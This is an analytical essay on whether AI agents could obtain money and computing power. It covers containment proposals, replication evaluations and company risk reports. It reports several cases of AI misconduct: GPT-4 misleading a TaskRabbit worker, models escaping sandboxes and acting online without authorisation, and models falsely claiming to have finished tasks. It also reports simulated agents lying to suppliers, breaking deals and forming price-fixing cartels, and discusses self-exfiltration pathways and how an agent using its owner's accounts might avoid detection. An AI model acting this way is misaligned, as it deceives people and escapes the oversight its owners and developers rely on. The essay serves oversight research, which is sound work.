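The argument for instrumental convergence holds that resources help with almost any goal. Arbel and colleagues reply that, if so, whoever can take resources away has leverage over the agent. The two arguments therefore share weak points. An agent with no lasting goal wouldn't set out to accumulate money, and the threat of losing money wouldn't make it careful. To persuade sceptics, Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which readers can change the legal penalties and watch language models respond. This is some evidence that models can take a penalty into account. Outside the simulation, an agent would also have to judge its chance of being caught, and it might misjudge that chance or correctly conclude that it was small.

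The proposal relies mostly on control of computing power. Arbel and colleagues consider an agent that secretly copies its weights, the numbers that make up the model, to a server outside its company. The copy does nothing until somebody runs it, and running it costs money. They expect sellers of computing power to prefer dealing with an A-corp because they can enforce a contract with it. But a seller who has been paid in advance has little need to enforce a contract. Arbel and colleagues concede that some businesses like anonymous customers and that others would rather not ask who their customers are. They would therefore eventually require agents to present credentials in significant dealings and businesses to check them. A business that failed to check might share liability for the resulting harm. Sellers abroad would be harder to reach, though Arbel and colleagues hope that the need for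 access to US markets and computing power would lead many of them to take part.

The law professor Lynn LoPucki argued in 2018 for the opposite policy, a ban on businesses run by algorithms, because they would mostly be useful for crime. A related objection is that a deceptive AI could use an A-corp to build up resources legitimately until it is strong enough to stop obeying. Arbel and colleagues answer that such an AI would look for resources anyway, in less visible places, and that a lawful route to its goals makes breaking the law less attractive. Courts could also confiscate an A-corp's assets. This answer is reasonable for an A-corp with a few thousand dollars, but it gets weaker as the company grows because it depends on courts and owners still being able to take the assets away.

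The human owner may not be much of a safeguard. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which an owner normally risks only the money put into the company, partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps. Courts could still pursue owners who gave the company too little money to cover the harm it might do, or who used it to hide fraud. Arbel and colleagues would also accept stricter rules if experience showed they were needed.

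### Agent markets with a border

An A-corp determines who is accountable for an agent's money. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, are more concerned with where the money can go. They use "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another, and "permeability" for how much events in those markets affect the human economy. They think the world is heading by accident towards a large and highly permeable agent economy, and would prefer people to design one deliberately.

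They suggest a separate currency for agents, which could be exchanged for ordinary money only under supervision. An agent that took some of this currency from its owner couldn't spend it in an ordinary shop without first converting it, and a supervisor could stop it at that point. The two economies can't be separated completely, because a market cut off from the human economy would be useless. They also suggest that agents might exchange the currency for computing power, which an agent trying to copy itself would want. Supervisors would have to watch those purchases at least as closely as withdrawals of cash.

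Tomašev and colleagues would also give agents credentials that others can check and regulators can revoke, and they raise the possibility of a law against dealing with unregistered agents. Arbel and colleagues want something similar, but the two proposals differ over who should control the underlying identity. Tomašev and colleagues suggest identifiers that depend on no central authority, some of them recorded on a blockchain. Arbel and colleagues want a public registry that names human owners, and they consider the anonymity of blockchain systems a drawback. The registry seems better for containment because it identifies who is behind an agent, which revoking the agent's credentials doesn't do.

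Either proposal could create an enormous number of accounts to watch, the usual objection to admission. Arbel and colleagues reply that one A-corp can cover any number of agents, so there would be fewer entities to follow than there are now. They add that registering and funding each new company costs money, and that AT&T hasn't set up millions of subsidiaries to talk to its customers. But they also point out that people do create layers of companies to hide money. A small fee wouldn't stop an agent that expected to gain more than the fee.

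Tomašev and colleagues would have software do most of the monitoring. Automated overseers would flag suspicious activity, a second automated system could place a temporary hold on an account while it collected evidence, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. They argue that people alone would be too slow, citing the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse that trading algorithms are thought to have set off. A temporary hold is useful against an agent that is moving money out because it gives overseers time to investigate without first having to settle what the agent intended. However, it can only be placed on an account inside the system.

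No single company can establish the border. Tomašev and colleagues describe the border's permeability as the result of many people's choices, so changing it requires those people to cooperate. Products already on sale let agents cross the border. Wirex's agent, for example, can spend directly in the ordinary economy with its debit card. Tomašev and colleagues recommend small supervised trials, such as an agent market that manages a university campus's energy grid, before anyone builds these markets on a large scale.

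### What would count against containment

Every version of this view depends on most of an agent's resources staying where some firm can freeze them or switch them off. A few agents holding money elsewhere wouldn't refute it. But it would be seriously weakened if agents in realistic trials regularly moved enough money out of their owners' accounts to pay for their next machine before anyone intervened, even if investigators could later trace every payment.

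Supporters of exclusion also have to show that blocked customers mostly give up on agent payments. If password sharing rose at banks that blocked agents but stayed flat at banks that offered limited accounts, exclusion would be making the problem worse. The softer version, in which a person approves each payment, is easier to test. Researchers could mix a few payments to unknown recipients into dozens of routine ones. If most people approved the unfamiliar ones, human approval would add little protection.

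Supporters of admission are relying on agents to keep to the accounts and limits people give them. Their case would be weaker if agents with mandates often obtained further accounts without their owners' knowledge, or if serious losses came mainly from payments within the agents' limits. Automated oversight would look inadequate if the backlog of flagged accounts grew along with the number of agents.

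The A-corp depends on two further conditions. First, models must behave better when their company stands to lose money, including when the penalty is uncertain and the prompt doesn't mention it. If they took spare funds just as often when the company faced no penalty, the incentives would have failed. Second, computing power must be hard to get without credentials, which test purchases could check. If an unregistered agent could rent a machine for about the same price as a registered one, it would lose little by staying outside the system.

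## What replication tests show about getting money and compute

Evaluators have tested, mostly in simulation, whether AI agents can open accounts and buy computing power. Their main concern is autonomous replication, in which an AI system funds and runs copies of itself without human help. But an agent could gather money and computing power without copying itself, so tests of these early steps are useful even to people who doubt that replication will happen.

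### How evaluators divide replication into steps

In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. In one trial the model got a worker from TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to help with a step it couldn't complete, and misled the worker about why it needed help. A researcher carried out the model's browser actions for it, and the evaluators concluded that the model was not effective at replicating. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models on a set of "self-proliferation" tasks, divided into milestones to show how far a model got before it failed. The models passed some milestones but couldn't finish most of the tasks.

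The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* covers more of the process. The institute started from the outcome, a model replicating without human help, and used a version of fault tree analysis to work backwards to four abilities the model would need: obtaining its own weights, obtaining money or computing power, deploying a copy on a new machine, and keeping access to that machine while staying out of human control. The institute subdivided each ability until it reached something it could test, which produced 20 evaluations containing 65 tasks.

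Several of these tasks concern resources. The table sets them beside the position of an agent that already has its owner's accounts.

| Step | What the test measures | Results in early 2025 | If the agent has its owner's accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a cloud account | Whether the agent can sign up with a simulated provider | Models were good at using providers' websites | The owner may already have an account |
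| Passing an identity check | Whether the agent can satisfy a simple, simulated KYC check | Every model failed | The owner has already passed, but a new account may need a new check |
| Getting money | Whether the agent can persuade simulated people to give it some | Some success | The agent can spend what the owner has |
| Paying in crypto | Whether the agent can create a Bitcoin wallet and send a payment | Models were good at crypto transactions | The owner may already have a funded wallet |
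| Buying computing power | Whether the agent can choose and start a suitable machine | Models did well | The agent can use the owner's cloud key |

The institute concludes only that a model that can't perform all the tasks in this kind of test probably can't replicate, since a model that performed them all might still fail in practice. Even that conclusion depends on the fault tree covering every route. For example, a model that fails the identity check could still get a bank account if somebody else had passed the check for it.

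The institute makes nearly the same point when it says that models would face significant barriers to the traditional financial system "without human enablers". Someone who lends an agent a bank login is an enabler in this sense, even if they don't mean to be, because the login gets the agent past the one acquisition step in the table that every model failed.

### How far the models got

The institute tested seven leading models for the first RepliBench results. The best of them scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on 9 of the 20 when the institute counted only the hardest version of each. These scores are less impressive than they look because they give the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, *p*, then:

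P(at least one success in ten) = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

If *p* is 7%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 52%, so a model could clear the 50% mark on a task that it fails 93% of the time. Whether this is a problem depends on what happens after a failure. An agent trying to start a cloud machine can usually try again a minute later, so ten attempts seems a fair allowance. Ten seems far too many for an identity check, where a few failures might get the application blocked.

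In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published results covering a longer period for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models improved at a similar pace on the institute's other tests of autonomy. On software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour, the best models' success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. The rise on RepliBench may therefore reflect general improvement at long computer tasks more than any specific skill at replication.

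A score of 60% is an average over several different abilities, so it doesn't mean that a model can get 60% of the way to replicating. One of those abilities is obtaining the model's weights, which an agent doesn't need if it pays for a model over the internet. The institute also found that the top models were better at simplified versions of the early steps, getting money and computing power, than at deploying copies and keeping access to the machines. This is more reassuring about replication, which also requires the later steps, than about resource acquisition, which depends on the early ones.

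These results are from the third quarter of 2025, and models have changed a great deal since. The institute estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap held for replication tasks, then by about spring 2026 anyone could have downloaded a model that matched these results.

The finding that models struggle with the later steps is probably also out of date. The 2026 paper on hacking and self-replication reported models copying themselves onto machines they had broken into. More recently, METR examined an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes METR's view that it was "a substantial step above" its predecessor on tasks with checkable results. METR also passed on a report from Anthropic that the model solved most of a set of research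 problems, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. Setting up a working copy of an agent on a rented server is a much smaller technical job than solving one of those problems.

Performance on identity checks is harder to predict, because it depends on what the bank or cloud provider asks for as well as on the model, and those requirements can change even if the model doesn't. The institute expected scores on its own check to improve substantially with the next models, and models that can do a month of research can presumably also fill in forms. But a score on one simple check is a poor guide to how a model would do with a firm that asks for more.

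### Ability when nobody is watching

The institute ran RepliBench in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and replaced payment firms and cloud providers with simulated versions where it could. This keeps test agents from opening accounts at real banks, but a simulated provider has only the obstacles its designers thought to include. A real one might suddenly redesign its sign-up page, or decline a payment without giving a reason.

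It also tested the steps separately. Suppose an agent has to open an account, fund it, rent a machine and start a program there, and has a 60% chance at each step. If the chances are independent and it gets only one try at each, it will finish all four about 13% of the time:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13

If the agent gets three tries at each step, its chance of passing any one step rises to about 94%, and its chance of finishing all four rises to about 77%. The numbers are invented, but they show that scores on individual steps are a poor guide to success on the whole sequence. Whether the same agent is likely to finish depends on whether anyone stops it after a failure.

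The institute notes that a model would have to complete the actions in sequence "while remaining undetected". RepliBench has no fraud team to detect it, but in the real world someone often would. A score for buying computing power shows whether the machine started, but not whether a provider's staff would have questioned the order or the owner would have noticed the charge. Tests of ability also leave out banks, payment firms and cloud providers, which can each see different parts of the sequence.

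An agent that makes more attempts is more likely to succeed, but it also leaves more evidence. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-twenty chance of making somebody take a closer look. After ten attempts, the agent with a 7% success rate would score 52% on the usual measure, but there would also be about a 40% chance that somebody had taken a closer look. A useful test of detection would report both numbers. It would also need real reviewers, or at least people playing the part, to handle the agent's activity mixed in with that of ordinary customers.

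The second number would also change if an agent used its owner's accounts. The agent could skip some steps and so make fewer attempts, and its activity would look more like a customer's. RepliBench can't show how large that advantage is, because its agents start without an established customer's history.

Replication tests also don't measure what a model would do unprompted, because evaluators tell it to carry out the task. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* states that even a perfect score would not show that a model would try to replicate spontaneously. When it published the results in 2025, the institute had no evidence of models attempting this on their own.

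The scores could also be too low. In the early 2025 tests, some models claimed to have finished a task without taking any action. Others noticed that the environment was simulated and then refused to continue, or skipped parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious. Counting these as failures underestimates what the model can do. The institute later used an automated monitor to check more than 2,700 transcripts from its tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found no model reasoning openly about underperforming, although a few models noticed that they were in a test and acted differently.

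Newer models seem to notice more often when they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real settings. In a replication test, such suspicion could skew the results in either direction. A model might refuse a task it could do, or it might treat the test as a game and do something it would avoid with real money.

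Models have occasionally reached the real internet during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because a contractor had misconfigured a test environment. In a separate cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately provided internet access, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for these tests. Because the incidents involved unauthorised actions, they provide little evidence about buying things through permitted channels. But in a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar asked Anthropic how one of its models "attempted to obtain funds" and how close it came. A full answer could be more useful than another score from a simulation, particularly if it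 explained who or what stopped the attempt.

### What Anthropic tests before release

Developers are well placed to fill some of these gaps because they test their models before anyone outside can use them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, runs to more than 300 pages. It has sections on biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and covert activity that might escape a monitor, but none on replication or resource acquisition. Anthropic may still have tested for either.

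The part closest to ordinary commerce is Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Anthropic lists it among the benchmarks for professional work, next to tests of finance and office tasks. A high score is therefore a selling point, but the same skill would help an agent earn money to cover its own costs. Anthropic has also considered how models behave in such settings, since Andon Labs, which created Vending-Bench, contributed to the card's alignment assessment.

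Anthropic discusses dangerous behaviour more fully in separate risk reports. Its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 defines sabotage as a model using powerful access inside an organisation to exploit, manipulate or tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. The definition depends on the effect of the model's actions, so it doesn't exclude purchases. An agent in a company's finance department that secretly bought computing power for a dangerous copy of itself could well meet it. A personal assistant that moved $100 of its user's savings and rented a small server probably wouldn't, because a household isn't the sort of organisation Anthropic has in mind and moving $100 is far from catastrophic.

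Anthropic then describes eight pathways by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe. One of them, "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation", includes paying for computing power. In this scenario the model copies its own weights, or another model's, to an outside server and sets up the software to run them. It then supports itself well enough to pay for more computing power, or steals it. Anthropic gives several reasons to think the risk is low:

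- its monitoring would probably notice a failed attempt to take the weights;
- it found no sign that the model had hidden goals that would lead it to try;
- a copy that did get out would have limited scope to cause a catastrophe;
- security measures protect the weights themselves;
- the copy might soon shut down because of technical errors or lack of funds.

Anthropic rated the last two reasons as weak, so even in February it wasn't relying on money being hard for a model to get.

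Most of the protection comes at the start of the pathway, where the model has to get its weights out of Anthropic. An agent working through a customer's accounts could skip that step and pay Anthropic for the model like any other customer, as Qu and colleagues expect many copies to do. Security on the weights would then make no difference. Anthropic would still receive every request the agent sent, and could cut off service if it recognised what was happening. But Anthropic concedes, in discussing other AI developers that use Claude, that it can monitor outside deployments far less well than its own.

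None of the eight pathways begins with a customer's account, though Anthropic allows that other pathways exist. Two concern use outside the company, by other AI developers and by major governments. There is a case for these priorities, since one well-chosen act of sabotage in an AI laboratory could affect every later model, and it is hard to think of anything comparable an agent could do with one person's debit card. The case is weaker if small gains by many agents could add up, and Anthropic's safety argument for Opus 4.6 doesn't rely on any measurement of whether they could.

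The February report does address resource acquisition, but in a review of whether Anthropic's training might reward models for seeking power. Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, detailed information about each of its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model earns rewards for doing tasks. Claude scored each environment from 0 to 100 on how likely it was to encourage broad ambitions or power-seeking. Anthropic told it to look for tasks in which gathering resources, gaining influence or avoiding shutdown would help. Scoring failed to run on a small number of environments, and none of the others scored above 18.

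This is useful evidence about where a drive to gather resources might come from, and few other developers could produce it because it requires access to the whole training system. But Anthropic didn't precisely define the narrow tasks it hoped to find, and it relied on one of its own models to judge them. An environment could also look harmless but teach a habit that causes problems elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility for reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score without doing the task properly. The scores are for the training environments, so they can't show what the finished model would do with a funded account.

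Later documents keep much the same structure. Anthropic's April report on Claude Mythos Preview again has a section on self-exfiltration and autonomous operation, as well as a section on other pathways and an appendix on power-seeking. In November, Anthropic presented its assessment of Mythos 5.2 as a set of changes to an existing argument. As thezvi describes it, Anthropic found that the new model was better at acting covertly and that some of its earlier evidence had become weaker, but it did not change its overall conclusion. thezvi broadly agrees that the risk is still low, but worries that updating an argument this way encourages a company to dismiss each change as too small to matter. It also makes it easy to keep overlooking a route that the first version left out.

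The November tests do examine one kind of unauthorised access in detail. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which they could solve only by escaping it. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement in respecting barriers, but an agent doesn't have to cross a barrier to use a bank login or cloud key that its owner has given it. To learn how a model would use that access, a developer would have to give it a funded account and a long task, and count the purchases that the task didn't need.

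## Whether agents can earn money and win people's help

An agent that rents a computer has to keep paying for it. While the agent uses its owner's accounts, the owner pays. To keep running after it loses that access, the agent needs its own income or people willing to help it.

### The break-even condition

An agent that sells its work covers its costs when:

pay per accepted task × number of tasks accepted > model costs + hosting costs + platform costs

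Model costs are the charges for using a language model, hosting costs are the charges for the computer the agent runs on, and platform costs are what a marketplace or payment firm keeps. This is a simpler form of the test in Qu and colleagues' economic loop. Most of the difficulty is in getting work accepted, since failed attempts also cost money.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent repairs small faults on websites for $20 a job. It attempts 50 jobs a week, and clients accept and pay for 10 of them. Each attempt costs $3 in model charges, hosting costs $15 a week, and the marketplace keeps 10% of the pay. The agent makes a profit of $15 a week. In the table, each row after the first makes one further change.

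| Illustrative week | Jobs accepted | Pay per job | Income | Model | Hosting | Platform | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | $20 | $200 | $150 | $15 | $20 | $15 |
| Model price halves | 10 | $20 | $200 | $75 | $15 | $20 | $90 |
| Rival agents push pay down | 10 | $12 | $120 | $75 | $15 | $12 | $18 |
| Rivals also win half the jobs | 5 | $12 | $60 | $75 | $15 | $6 | −$36 |

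The lowest pay at which the agent breaks even is:

(model cost per attempt ÷ acceptance rate + hosting cost per accepted job) ÷ (1 − platform's share)

That comes to $18.33 at the starting point, $10 after the model price halves, and $20 in the last row, so losing half the accepted jobs cancels the entire saving from the cheaper model.

Model prices do fall that fast. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested coding agents on tasks in the web framework Ruby on Rails. They spent $146 on 63 runs with Claude Fable 5, of which 57 succeeded. Fable 5.1, released in September, had 58 successful runs for $75. The cost per successful run fell from $2.56 to $1.29 in about three months.

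On harder work, how often an agent fails matters more than the price of each attempt. In September, according to Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*, GPT-6 Astra solved 28% of 30 Android programming tasks at an average cost of $375.70 for the full set. That is about $12.50 per attempt but nearly $45 per solved task. On average the model got 82% of the way to a complete solution, but few clients would pay for an unfinished repair.

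Even $45 is much less than a human programmer would charge, so an agent could make a good profit if clients kept paying human rates. They probably wouldn't for long, because anyone can rent the same model at the same price, including clients, who could give the job to their own agents. Pay should then fall towards the cost of running the model, leaving little profit for an agent with nothing else to offer.

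A simulation in *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) gives some idea of how agents cope when paid work is scarce. Each simulated world had six agents and three cybersecurity puzzles a day. Agents earned energy units by solving puzzles. Each agent used 3 units a day plus 0.08 for every call to the model, and dropped out if it reached zero. Across the 12 worlds in the main experiment, the agents earned 944 units. At those rates, they used about 3,800, most of which came from the units they started with.

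The available puzzles could have supported all six agents, but the agents solved too few of them. They also competed for access to the work. When they elected one agent to hand out the puzzles, that agent kept a larger share for itself. Zhang and Shang chose the rewards and charges, so the shortfall doesn't show what agents would earn in the real world.

The break-even condition matters much less while somebody else pays the bills. If the agent in the table ran on its owner's model subscription and cloud account, it would take in $54 even in its worst week, while the owner would pay $90 for the model and hosting. An agent can therefore gather money through its owner's accounts without being profitable, though it would have to be profitable to keep running after the owner stops paying.

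### Shops with real money

Stories about agents that made money usually leave out the costs. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At their figure of a dollar an hour, running it nonstop that week would have cost $168, leaving about $32. The earnings come from one person's account of one week, and people whose agents earned nothing have less reason to write about their results.

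Qu and colleagues also cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test on freelance projects, in which a leading agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. At $3 per attempt, as in the example above, that rate would mean spending $120 on the model for every job a client accepted. The result is old, and today's models would surely do better.

Anthropic's shop trials are more useful because the company tracked losses as well as sales. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first trial, in which the company and the testing firm Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked Claude into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

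By December 2025 the agent was running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and also had shops in New York and London. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) found that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. Better models were part of the reason, but the agent could also now see what it had paid for each item, collect money before placing an order and compare suppliers in a web browser. One of the most helpful changes was making it follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic also appointed a second agent as chief executive to impose some discipline, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

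Even with a positive margin on snacks, the agents were far from supporting themselves. People delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and got the agents out of awkward deals. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes staff helping with ordering and restocking for a fee, so the agents bore some of the cost of this help. The shopkeeper also could not pay suppliers itself, so a person checked every purchase. An agent with its owner's card could buy more freely, but nobody would be there to catch its mistakes.

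Customers could still talk the agent out of its money. Wall Street Journal reporters, who had one of the machines in their newsroom, manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them run a business like a friend who wants to be nice. An agent that, unlike the ones in these trials, cared more about money than about pleasing people might not have this weakness.

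Andon Labs began a more ambitious trial in April 2026. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), it leased a shop in San Francisco for three years at $7,500 a month and gave an agent named Luna, also built on Claude, a $100,000 budget, a company credit card and instructions to turn a profit. After five months a little over $60,000 remained, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Revenue was about $20,000, and the AI cost about the same. Citing Bloomberg, bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* reports that Luna had estimated the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. The shop took in roughly $130 a day.

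The true loss is probably more than $40,000. With $20,000 coming in and $60,000 left, Luna must have spent about $60,000 from its budget. Five months' rent and the AI bill come to $57,500, which would leave $2,500 for stock, decorators and wages, so Andon Labs presumably paid for some of these separately.

Some of the problems were specific to this shop. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna priced a $25 book at $48 and that the founders never expected the business to be lucrative. An agent trying only to make money would be unlikely to open a boutique in an expensive neighbourhood, since online work needs no lease. But even with free premises and stock, the shop would have made no profit, because the AI bill used up all the revenue.

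Early sales can also make an agent look more successful than it is. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) looked at a Stockholm café two weeks after Andon Labs put another agent in charge. A new café tends to be busy for two weeks whoever runs it, and its sales have to cover rent, wages and coffee before it makes a profit.

### Simulated businesses and price-fixing

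Agents do much better when the business is simulated. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into just over $8,000. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached a record $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. That is about 18% of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could make, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

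Andon Labs has also made models compete with one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes one contest in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, ran rival vending machines on a simulated busy street in San Francisco. The models could email each other under pseudonyms.

The models tried to limit competition by agreeing on minimum prices, which is usually illegal when businesses do it. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch passage that Reece (2026) quotes. TechFeed reports that Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. Opus 5 also set itself up as a wholesaler without being asked, and offered rivals discounts if they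 followed its retail prices.

Other models have behaved similarly. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Claude Fable 5 lying to a supplier about a cheaper competitor and planning to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better but earned less. It still joined some cartels, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports none of the deception or power-seeking that the company had seen in earlier models. According to etailment, Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, told reporters that more ruthless models had been more profitable in tests.

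If that pattern holds, part of the simulated profit comes from conduct that would get a real business into trouble. An agent using its owner's accounts would make these deals in the owner's name, and a cheated supplier or a competition regulator would go to the owner first. Honest agents would also find it harder to support themselves than the best scores suggest.

It is hard to tell how much of this behaviour would carry over to real trade. Luna was running on the same Fable 5 in July when an employee who had promised to be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late, and it recorded "no issue". The instructions differed, since Vending-Bench asks models to maximise their money, but a model that schemes when selling simulated drinks can evidently be lenient in a real shop. Petersson worries about the reverse, because nobody has established that a model that misbehaves when it thinks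 it is in a game will always know when the situation is real.

### Three weeks of trading

*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial with real money. For 21 days, 3,505 agents traded more than 5,000 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, for the people who had supplied it. Owners set the risk level and trade size and could describe a strategy in words, but only the agents could choose which of 12 memecoins to buy and sell. Memecoins are crypto tokens whose value depends mainly on jokes and attention. Every agent used the same model, Qwen3-235B.

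The agents' trades added up to about $20 million. This is turnover, which counts the same dollar each time it changes hands, so it could be high even if every agent lost money. Each trade carried a 2.3% fee, and the fees totaled about $460,000. An agent that bought a token and later sold it needed the price to rise by nearly 5% to break even. Because only agents traded in this market, one agent's gain came largely from the others' losses.

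Barton and colleagues don't report overall profit, but their figures suggest that most owners didn't make one. The most successful active group was the 87 owners who set up their agents through the controls and never used the chat, 41% of whom made a profit after fees. Owners who gave specific instructions, such as when to sell, made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who just asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. Nobody assigned owners to these groups at random, so the careful ones may simply have been better traders. Still, "make money" seems to be a poor instruction, and a self-supporting agent would be giving itself roughly the same one.

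The agents also hindered one another. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour. They hadn't communicated, but they ran on the same model and watched the same prices. When agents all spot the same opportunity at once, they raise the price for each other, much as agents competing to repair websites lower the pay for that work.

The trial went well as a test of whether agents can operate a financial account, with 99.9% of the valid trades they submitted going through. Much of this success was due to the team, which revised the agents' instructions 24 times in the three weeks before launch. In early tests, 57% of decisions to sell cited rules that the agents had made up, and the team reduced this to 3%. An agent on its own would have to notice such a fault itself, and would lose money on bad trades until it did.

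The agents could not withdraw money or change their own settings, so gains and losses stayed in an account that the owner could check. A shared brokerage login might not have those limits, and an agent could then gamble with its owner's savings without bearing the losses. But an agent that could already move the savings to its own wallet would have little reason to trade with them first, since it could lose the money it wanted.

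### Gifts and hired help

Some people will give an AI money for nothing in return. The best-known case is Truth Terminal, an account on the social network X whose posts came from a language model that the researcher Andy Ayrey had trained. In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October someone else created a memecoin, GOAT, based on one of the account's running jokes. The account endorsed the coin, and within weeks GOAT had a market value of hundreds of millions of dollars. Admirers also sent tokens to the account's wallet, which brought its holdings to more than $1 million on paper.

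The account could have spent only a small part of this on computers. The market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins. Other people owned most of the coins, and selling a large number at once would have driven the price down. Ayrey also vetted the posts and looked after the wallet. This was one success in a crypto boom, and we hear much less about accounts that posted jokes and received nothing.

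An agent with its owner's social media account would start with an audience and the trust the owner had built. It might not need a viral joke to get help, since a few friends would probably answer a plain request. But some of them would also call the owner to ask what was wrong. A public appeal reaches more people but attracts more attention, which is a drawback for an agent that depends on the owner not noticing.

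People can also help an agent with work it can't do through a screen. Luna advertised on the job site Indeed, held about 20 interviews by video call with its camera off, and hired two people. It found painters and contractors through the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review. RentAHuman, which opened in early 2026, lists people specifically for agents to hire for errands, but Luna's experience suggests that an agent with a card and a phone line doesn't need a specialised service.

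SFist reports that Luna didn't tell its two employees at the outset that an AI would be their only boss, though it admitted that it was an AI when an applicant remarked that she couldn't see its face. Someone who does a small job for an agent may know even less about why the agent wants it done.

However, Andon Labs, the company behind Luna, signed the lease, helped with permits, and legally employed the staff, with guaranteed pay. An agent with somebody's inbox and card could probably hire a person for a single errand, as GPT-4 did in the 2023 test with a TaskRabbit worker, but regular staff need a legally recognized employer. If the agent used its owner's name, the owner would become that employer, perhaps unknowingly, and would receive the paperwork.

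Managing people was harder for Luna than finding them. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs prompted it to look for its policies and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. According to SFGate, as quoted by Slashdot, the employee had also been charging snacks to the shop's credit card. An agent with secret plans would have even more trouble managing people, because it could hardly complain to anyone about a helper who took its money.

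Owners may soon give agents all these powers at once. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, which lets people turn a business over to agents with access to email, phone, banking and a browser. It is a research preview with a waiting list. Such an agent wouldn't need to invent a reason to hire someone or pay a new supplier, since both are part of running a business.

### Persuasion

An agent that asks for a gift or a favour has to persuade someone, and the business trials offer only small examples of this. SFist reports that Luna failed to schedule anyone for the shop's opening day, then got one of its new employees to come in at the last minute. But the employee was earning a wage, which makes a request much easier to grant. In the vending contest, Sol persuaded both its rivals to agree to a minimum price, though they were other models and had no real money to lose.

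An agent with access to its owner's email account could write to everyone the owner knows with very little effort, so it could get help even if most of them ignored it. But the owner could see the messages in the sent folder and any replies in the inbox.

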